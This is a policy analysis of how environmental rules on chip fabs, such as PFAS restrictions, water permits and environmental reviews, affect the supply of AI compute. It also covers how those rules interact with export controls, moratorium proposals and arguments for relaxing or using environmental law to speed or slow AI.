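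Packaging also has more substitutes than leading-edge fabrication. ASE and Amkor can do some of the work, and Intel sells a competing technology. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports that shortages are already pushing orders to other chipmakers, packaging companies and overseas fabs. A rule that closed one packaging plant would therefore probably do less lasting damage than one that closed a leading-edge fab. Smaller chip designers would suffer most, because Nvidia has already reserved about half of the CoWoS wafers expected in 2026 (Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain*).

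A chipmaker that can't build in one country may build in another, but too slowly to make up for a one-year delay. In October 2026 TSMC announced an additional 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, and plans to start production there in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement. Fabs are built unusually fast in Taiwan. If Arizona refused a permit, a replacement in Tainan could make up most of the lost output from about the second year. But if Arizona only delayed the permit by 12 months, the original fab would open before the replacement.

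An estimate of relocation should count only fabs that TSMC adds because another is delayed. Including fabs that would have been built anyway makes the estimate too high. TSMC plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, all to meet demand that it already expects. If one of them is late, the others can replace its output only if they have spare capacity.

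There is no well-documented case of an environmental rule moving a leading-edge fab or an HBM line to another country. TSMC gave customer demand as its reason for the extra Tainan fab. Future relocation because of such rules is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

Inventories of existing chips offer little protection. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200 accelerators at the end of 2025, but Nvidia was probably holding them for Chinese customers until it could get export approval.

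A cut in chip production reduces total AI compute by a smaller percentage than it reduces output, because AI companies also use the accelerators already in data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. If companies added 4.5 million a quarter, the total would reach 33 million after a year. Losing 4.5 million of the year's additions would reduce output by 25% but the total stock by only 14%. The effect on the total would shrink in later years as the stock grew.

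### Short and long forecasts of advanced AI

A loss of output also amounts to a delay. If accelerator output doubles every year, a 6% loss delays any given level of output by about one month. TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis-2Q26* (2026) forecasts that AI server shipments will grow by about 30.5% in 2026. At that rate, the delay would be nearly three months. How much the delay matters depends on how soon AI will have its largest effects, and forecasters disagree about this by decades.

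Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting group AI Futures Project give one of the shortest timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In November they predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

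The panel surveyed in April and May 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expects to wait much longer. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a median of 2047.

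If the short forecast is right, most of the rules come too late to matter. Epoch AI estimates that a processor leaves the fab about ten weeks before the finished accelerator is sold, so it has to leave by mid-October 2027 for its accelerator to be sold that year. TSMC's second Arizona fab is due to begin volume production only in the third quarter of 2027, and a permit problem there could remove at most a few weeks of early output before 2028. Micron's New York fab won't make memory until 2030. The European PFAS ban can't begin before 2029 on any likely timetable.

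Only a sudden interruption at an operating plant could noticeably affect the supply of AI compute by the end of 2027. The cause might be a long drought in Taiwan, a wastewater order like the one that shut part of ASE's packaging plant in 2013, or another halt at a chemical plant with few competitors. Such events are rare, but they would reduce supply immediately, before anyone could build a replacement.

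On the long forecast, even the end of the European exemption for chipmaking could matter, since it would come between 2041 and 2043. But chipmakers would have at least 15 years to find substitutes, build elsewhere or persuade the EU to extend the exemption. A temporary delay to one fab in the 2020s would hardly affect how much compute exists in 2050.

The rules on new plants could matter most if advanced AI arrives in the 2030s. Micron's first New York fab, Samsung's fabs at Yongin and ASML's second campus are all due to add capacity between about 2029 and the mid-2030s. A year's delay to any of them could affect compute in 2032 or 2035, but would come too late to matter under the short forecast. Neither group of forecasters rules out arrival in the 2030s, although it is not the central estimate of either group.

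### How the rules fare against the three conditions

None of the rules and disputes in the table clearly meets all three conditions for unplanned compute policy. The first two come closest, and both involve memory, so they matter more if the memory shortage continues.

The confidence ratings are judgements about how likely each row is to remain unchanged with better data. "High" means a change would be surprising, and "low" means one new document could change the row. The most useful new data would be chipmakers' internal construction schedules and quarterly output for each fab, which companies rarely publish.

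| Rule or dispute | Changed a decision about a plant? | Matters for AI chips? | Output lost and not soon replaced? | Confidence | Data that would change the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water permits for Yongin | Probably: they held up the pipeline for about 18 months | Yes | Unclear | Low | When SK hynix would have started building without the dispute |
| Environmental review of Micron's New York fab | Probably: work began about a year late | Yes, if the fab makes memory for HBM | Unclear; Idaho may cover part of it | Low | Micron's schedule before the review; the HBM supply in 2030 |
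| European PFAS restriction | Not yet | Yes, mainly through ASML | Not yet, but likely if ASML lost an essential part | Low | The final wording on machinery, spare parts and exports |
| PFAS emission rules at 3M's Belgian plant, 2022 | Yes | Yes, as a supplier of coolant | No visible loss of chips | Moderate | Fabs' coolant stocks and output in 2022 |
| Power-line permits for Yongin | Not for a fab, so far | Yes | Not yet | Moderate | A Samsung fab that is ready before its electricity |
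| US review of new chemicals | Perhaps: some suppliers may avoid the US market | A little, for now | No: Asian fabs can use the same chemicals | Moderate | Approval dates compared with the dates when fabs needed each chemical |
| Dutch nitrogen rules and grid queue | No | Yes, through ASML | No | Moderate | A later opening date for ASML's campus |
| Taiwan's nuclear phase-out and carbon fee | No | Yes | No | Moderate | A leading-edge fab that is refused power |
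| Taiwan's water rules | Yes, but only the design of water systems | Yes | No | High | A fall in wafer output during a longer drought |
| US limits on fab wastewater | No | Yes, for some plants | No | High | A binding PFAS limit or cancelled permit that stops a fab |
| EU limits on lead; EU and US limits on fluorinated gases | No | Yes | No | High | A refusal to renew an important exemption |

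## How environmental rules interact with deliberate compute governance

Governments also restrict AI chips deliberately, mainly through American export controls. Environmental rules can help or hinder these policies by changing where fabs are and what officials know about them, though the effects have been small so far. The Trump administration wants to relax environmental law partly to secure the supply of AI chips and data centres. Nobody seems to have proposed using chemical or water law to slow AI, and doing so would be slow, imprecise and open to challenge in court.

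### Why governments can control compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give the standard argument for governing AI through its hardware. AI developers need data, algorithms and compute, and four properties make compute the easiest of the three to control:

- It is detectable, because frontier AI takes thousands of chips in data centres that draw a lot of power.
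- It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their speed.
- It comes from very few suppliers, above all TSMC and ASML.

Governments can use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce rules. The paper's 19 contributors disagree about which of these policies are desirable. They also note that control through compute weakens over time, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Some dangerous models may never need much computing power. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a hundredth of the amount used to train GPT-4.

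Chip fabs are large, fixed in place, few in number and easy to inspect, so environmental regulators and the officials who govern compute often have authority over the same plants.

### The instruments in late 2026

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how the controls later spread from chips to AI models, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In June 2026, the government used this authority to require Anthropic, an American AI developer, to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person.

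The newest chip controls took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 760 Nvidia H100s at about 15,800 units each. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

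Congress may soon go further. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that three chip bills would join the Senate's annual defence bill. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed including them in the final package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment.

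The third, the Chip Security Act, is about where chips end up. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the version introduced in 2025, which would require advanced chips to carry security mechanisms before export. These could include regular check-ins with a server to confirm a chip's location. Exporters would also have to report evidence that chips had been diverted or tampered with.

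Reporting duties for AI developers are less consistent. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when training a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 order set an American reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Other proposals would control the pace of AI development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside AI companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and rules on the overall pace. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that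 Anthropic will wait 14 days before a new frontier model helps improve the next one, while the proposed law would require 60 to 90 days. Amodei opposes a pause and wants to keep export controls on China.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a pause on AI data centres. Sanders's Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop the construction and upgrading of them until Congress passed laws on AI safety, workers and the environment. It would also ban exports of chips for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. The bill doesn't restrict fabs, but it would make American chip exports depend partly on other countries' environmental rules.

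### When plants move, some control moves with them

A government has the most control over chip plants on its own territory, where it can inspect them, demand records or stop production. If an environmental rule leads a company to build a plant abroad, the government there gains those powers instead.

Location matters less for American export controls, because the foreign direct product rule lets the United States control chips made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule kept its worldwide scope for advanced chips. If a permit dispute led TSMC to move a fab from Arizona to Taiwan, the United States could still ban sales of the fab's chips to China. But it could no longer inspect the fab on its own authority or order the fab to supply American customers first in a crisis. Taiwan would gain control over the plant, and it already uses such control to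 keep TSMC's overseas fabs at least a generation behind those at home.

The Dutch government has unusual influence over the chip industry through ASML. *Building the Pause Button*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt frontier AI development, calls ASML one of the most important potential choke points and notes that it needs Dutch permits to export its EUV machines. If ASML moved its assembly to another country, officials there could gain a say over exports. ASML warned in 2024 that it might expand abroad, citing policy on skilled migrants as well as environmental limits, but it stayed.

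*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should keep the chip supply chain concentrated so that inspectors would have fewer plants to monitor if countries ever agreed to restrain AI. It recommends letting chipmaking equipment spread only to places likely to accept such inspections. By this reasoning, environmental rules that discouraged new fabs in several countries and left production in Taiwan would make an agreement easier to verify. They would also leave the world more exposed to a drought or blockade there. These effects are hypothetical, because no environmental rule is known to have moved a leading-edge fab.

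### Subsidies and exemptions weaken environmental rules

Governments that pay for fabs often also remove environmental obstacles to them. Congress exempted many fabs from the federal environmental review that CHIPS Act grants had triggered. New York approved Micron's fabs for the sake of national security and chip supply, even though they conflicted with the state's climate targets.

The federal government now makes similar arguments in court. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has sued the AI developer xAI, accusing it of running gas turbines for a data centre without the required air permits (Coleman, 2026). In June 2026, the Justice Department moved to intervene and have the case dismissed. A month later, it supported Micron against the groups challenging the company's New York fab. In both cases, the department put the supply of compute ahead of citizens' ability to enforce environmental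 law.

Exemptions can also make the chip supply less secure in the long run. If suppliers expect governments to exempt chipmakers indefinitely because AI is so important, they have less reason to develop PFAS-free materials. Fabs would then keep depending on a few fluorochemical plants, such as 3M's in Belgium.

A government can subsidize a fab without weakening environmental protection. It could require the fab to separate and treat its PFAS waste as a condition of the subsidy, for example, and the chipmaker would have a good reason to accept.

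### Permits and reports reveal capacity

Some of the best public information about fabs comes from environmental documents. Micron's final impact statement revealed the new construction schedule for its New York fabs. The permit for the nearby wastewater plant gives the flow the county expects to handle. TSMC's sustainability report contains enough data to work out its average electricity use per wafer.

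An analyst could use such figures to estimate the output of a fab whose owner published nothing. If a fab drew 80 megawatts on average and used 1,900 kilowatt-hours per wafer, TSMC's average, it would make about 31,000 wafers a month. Leading-edge wafers need more electricity, and at 3,000 kilowatt-hours each, the same fab would make only about 19,500. Electricity data can show that a fab is large and running, but not exactly how much it makes or whether it makes AI processors or phone chips.

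Environmental reports are more useful for monitoring data centres, where most of the electricity runs the chips and their cooling. The moratorium bill would require public quarterly reports on the energy, water, emissions, wastewater and cooling chemicals of every AI data centre. Its sponsors want these reports partly for environmental reasons, but foreign governments and competitors could use them to estimate each site's computing power.

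Sastry and colleagues warn that reports on compute could leak trade secrets and help geopolitical rivals. Chipmakers already keep much of their chemistry secret. If they thought governments would also use environmental data to enforce export controls, they might fight harder to keep it confidential, and people living near fabs would learn less about what the fabs release.

### Export controls encourage duplicate fabs

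A country that can't buy advanced chips has a strong reason to make them. Sastry and colleagues warned that export controls would encourage China to build a supply chain without American involvement. Building one would be extremely difficult, but success could eventually reduce the United States' ability to govern AI through compute. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei since 2023 without EUV machines, which it isn't allowed to buy. China was subsidising its chip industry before the controls, so the controls can't explain all of its new fabs.

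These fabs operate under Chinese environmental law, which restricts older PFAS such as PFOS but doesn't ban the whole class. They may also pollute more per chip. In the PFAS model described earlier, a 7-nanometre chip made without EUV needs about 22% more PFAS-containing layers than one made with it. Low yields make this worse, because if only half as many chips on a wafer work, each working chip takes twice as much water, electricity and chemicals.

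An American security policy has therefore probably increased PFAS use per advanced chip in China. The size of the increase is unknown because Chinese fabs don't publish the data needed to check the model.

American subsidies meant to reduce dependence on Taiwan also encourage companies to build fabs that duplicate other plants. At 2026 levels of demand, the new fabs mostly add output. The duplication would be wasteful only if demand fell and some plants were underused.

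### How the two kinds of policy compare

| | Deliberate compute governance | Environmental rules on fabs |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | High: officials can select chips by speed, buyer and use | Low: one material or permit may affect every chip a fab makes |
| Speed | Days to months for a regulation | Years for a chemical ban; days for an order to stop work at one site |
| Reversibility | Sales can resume quickly, but fabs built in response remain | A permit can be restored quickly, but a cancelled fab takes years to replace |
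| Ease of evasion | Fairly easy through smuggling, front companies or remote access | Hard for a fab to hide, but companies can seek exemptions or move |
| Legal basis | National security and foreign policy | Health and the environment |

The biggest difference is that environmental rules don't single out AI chips. A PFAS ban applies to AI chips and car chips alike. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022, AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Their share is now much higher on the newest processes, where AI uses almost 60% of wafers. But even a rule that affected only those processes might not reduce the supply of AI chips. If it removed 10 of every 100 wafers and TSMC gave AI customers priority, AI would keep its 60 wafers while the supply for phones and other products fell from 40 to 30.

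Deliberate policy can be imprecise too. The moratorium bill covers any data centre above 20 megawatts that has racks with high power capacity or liquid cooling, even if it doesn't run AI. Some scientific supercomputers would meet that definition.

BIS filed its November export rule for publication on a Monday, and it took effect that Thursday, whereas the EU's PFAS restriction will have taken at least five years from proposal to law. But reversing an export rule can be messy. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some AI models, in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but didn't formally rescind most of it until November 2026, leaving companies unsure for 18 months which parts still applied.

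Export controls are also easier to evade than a fab's environmental permit. CSIS reports allegations that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the controls rely on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through other countries and prevent remote access, but provide no technical means of doing so. The November rule makes more remote access illegal but doesn't provide those means either. A fab can't be smuggled, and its owner has too much at stake to ignore a permit and is more likely to ask for an exemption.

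### The legal risk of using a law for another purpose

An American rule that restricted fab chemicals in order to slow AI would be vulnerable to three legal objections. Courts can overturn a regulation if the agency relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider. They can also reject a contrived justification, as the Supreme Court did in 2019 when it blocked a citizenship question from the census. And they can find that the agency lacked authority. In 2022, the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA couldn't use the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal without clear authorisation from Congress. In the EU, courts can annul a measure for "misuse of powers" if officials adopted it mainly for a purpose other than the stated one.

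Officials have more freedom to relax environmental rules for the sake of chips. The European Commission can adopt the PFAS restriction only if the chemicals pose an unacceptable risk to health or the environment, but it must also consider socio-economic effects, which can include a chip shortage. TSCA lets the EPA exempt a use of a restricted chemical if compliance would significantly disrupt the economy or national security. The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt plants from some limits on toxic emissions for up to two years at a time if the technology to comply isn't available and national security justifies the exemption. President Trump exempted certain chemical manufacturers in July 2025, as the newsletter site techyes notes.

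Even so, a government can stretch a law too far in this direction. The US Department of Energy used an emergency power to keep a Michigan coal plant open, and the administration cited AI as a new source of demand. E&E News' *Litigators build toolkit to fight AI data centers* reports that Earthjustice and the Sierra Club are challenging the order. They say the regional grid had spare power equal to about ten times the plant's output. If they are right, a court could reasonably doubt that there was an emergency.

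### Proposal one: relax environmental law to secure chips

The Trump administration is the most powerful supporter of this proposal. It plans to exempt more data-centre projects from detailed federal review and speed up EPA permits (Nathanson, 2025, *Environmental Regulations & AI?*). Its AI Action Plan also aims to speed up permits for chip factories and their materials (techyes). The Semiconductor Industry Association supports faster chemical approvals, and VerWey argued for faster fab permits in 2021. Some members of Congress would go much further. According to Earthjustice's *Policymakers are Playing Catch-Up with the AI Data Centers Race*, some of the more than 30 federal bills on AI data centres would override any environmental regulation that could slow AI development.

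The argument has four premises:

1. A country is safer and richer if it or its allies make more AI chips.
2. Environmental rules delay or prevent some of that production.
3. Relaxing the rules would add chips soon enough to matter.
4. The benefits outweigh the extra pollution.

There is little evidence for the second premise. None of the environmental rules has clearly reduced the number of AI accelerators, and slower construction explains most of the delay to Micron's first New York fab. Supporters can reply that the most important effects are still to come, since the PFAS restriction could affect ASML from 2029 and new memory fabs will still need permits for years to come. This supports acting on those two problems, but not overriding environmental law in general.

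The people who live with the pollution are also rarely the ones who profit from the chips. A government can compensate them or pay for better pollution treatment, but it may provoke more opposition if it takes away their say in the decision. In Hanam, South Korea, residents still voted against a converter station after the national government had gained the power to override the city.

People who fear advanced AI may reject the first premise, because more chips could mean less time to make AI safe. One answer, based on Amodei's position, is for a government to support chip production in allied countries, deny those chips to China, and limit how quickly developers use them to build more capable models. This works only if the limits on developers become law, and so far they are voluntary.

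The case for relaxing rules is strongest where an exemption would protect a critical supplier and do little environmental harm. Exempting the PFAS parts in ASML's machines from the European restriction would meet both conditions. Letting a large fab discharge unlimited PFAS into a small river would be much harder to justify, since treatment would probably raise the fab's costs without reducing its output.

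### Proposal two: use environmental law to slow AI

No named person or organisation appears to advocate using environmental rules on fabs to slow AI, but several people have proposed similar measures that don't rely on such rules.

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern Branwen argued that governments could delay brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer, by regulating chip fabs globally. Gwern didn't try to prove that this would be desirable, and warned that slower economic growth leads to deaths. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, the AI researcher David Krueger proposes stopping AI progress by closing advanced fabs under an international agreement, with compliance checks and compensation for the companies. PauseAI would use the chip industry's dependence on ASML. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Sanders's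 office, states openly that the two legislators' new bill is meant to pause AI development for the safety of humanity.

Opponents of data centres use environmental law mostly to protect their surroundings. Arnold & Porter's *Fast Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026) finds that opponents increasingly use state environmental-review laws. In May 2026, a Minnesota court temporarily stopped construction of a site intended for Google while it considered whether the environmental review was adequate, according to Tech Policy Press' *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom*. A company can move a data centre much more easily than a fab, so such cases may do little to reduce total compute.

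A case for using environmental law against fabs would need at least these premises:

1. Slower AI progress would make people safer.
2. Stricter environmental rules would reduce the supply of AI chips.
3. The production wouldn't move to a country less careful about AI.
4. Courts would allow it.

The second premise conflicts with how chipmakers allocate scarce wafers, because AI customers would probably be the last to lose them. Sastry and colleagues find serious drawbacks even in a direct limit on the number of AI chips made each year, which would be more precise than environmental rules. A limit would raise prices, hurt buyers who already struggle to afford compute and discourage investment in fabs. It also wouldn't let the government decide who gets the remaining chips. They describe an alternative in which governments buy most of the advanced chips at market prices and control their release.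 Companies would still want to build fabs, but whoever ran the reserve would have a great deal of power.

Gwern partly answers the concern about relocation by arguing that regulation wouldn't lead companies to replace large fabs with many small, scattered plants, because large fabs are so much cheaper per chip. Even if it did, the higher costs would slow progress. But this doesn't rule out a company building another large fab in a different country. To prevent that, Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and probably China would have to cooperate, and governments able to agree on that wouldn't need pollution law.

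The best defence against the legal objection is to enforce environmental law for its own sake. If a fab or data centre lacks a required permit, a court can stop it whatever the plaintiffs think about AI. Anyone who wanted slower AI could support such lawsuits openly. But the lawsuits would depend on finding real violations, which might not be at the plants that matter most for AI. The largest chemical rules also can't take effect soon enough for people who expect dangerous AI within two years.

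### Proposal three: keep the two apart

Environmental agencies could set pollution limits while governments use separate laws to increase or limit AI. Nobody seems to have defended this separation as a general principle for fabs. Sastry and colleagues come close, because they want compute controls to exclude consumer hardware and non-AI chips. Amodei's proposed law would slow AI through tests and waiting periods, without restricting chemicals or water.

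The argument for keeping environmental rules separate from AI controls is that governments have more precise tools for controlling AI, and that mixing the purposes damages both policies. If people suspected that a limit on PFAS in wastewater was meant to limit AI, companies would challenge it more often and the public might trust the evidence of harm less. A government that cites national security whenever a chipmaker wants a permit will find it harder to persuade courts and residents when the threat is real.

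Environmental rules will affect chips whether officials intend it or not. An agency that knew nothing about lithography could accidentally deprive ASML of an essential seal. Regulators can take these effects into account and still keep environmental regulation separate from compute governance. The EU's socio-economic committee, for example, can count a shortage of EUV machines against the PFAS restriction, just as it would count a shortage of medicines, without deciding whether AI should advance faster or slower.

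Some policies are designed to serve both environmental and compute governance aims. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the representative's office, presents the moratorium as a response to the economic, environmental and safety effects of AI. Legislators can lawfully combine aims because they write the statute, whereas an agency has to stay within the purposes the statute sets. Combining aims may still make a law less precise and harder to pass, since it needs support from people who care about different problems.

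The separation will least satisfy people who think AI needs urgent restraint, because a law written for that purpose may never pass. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, an Associated Press report published by PBS, described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber of Congress. But a coalition too weak to pass a law on data centres would also struggle to win strict chemical rules for fabs, which both parties have voted to subsidise.
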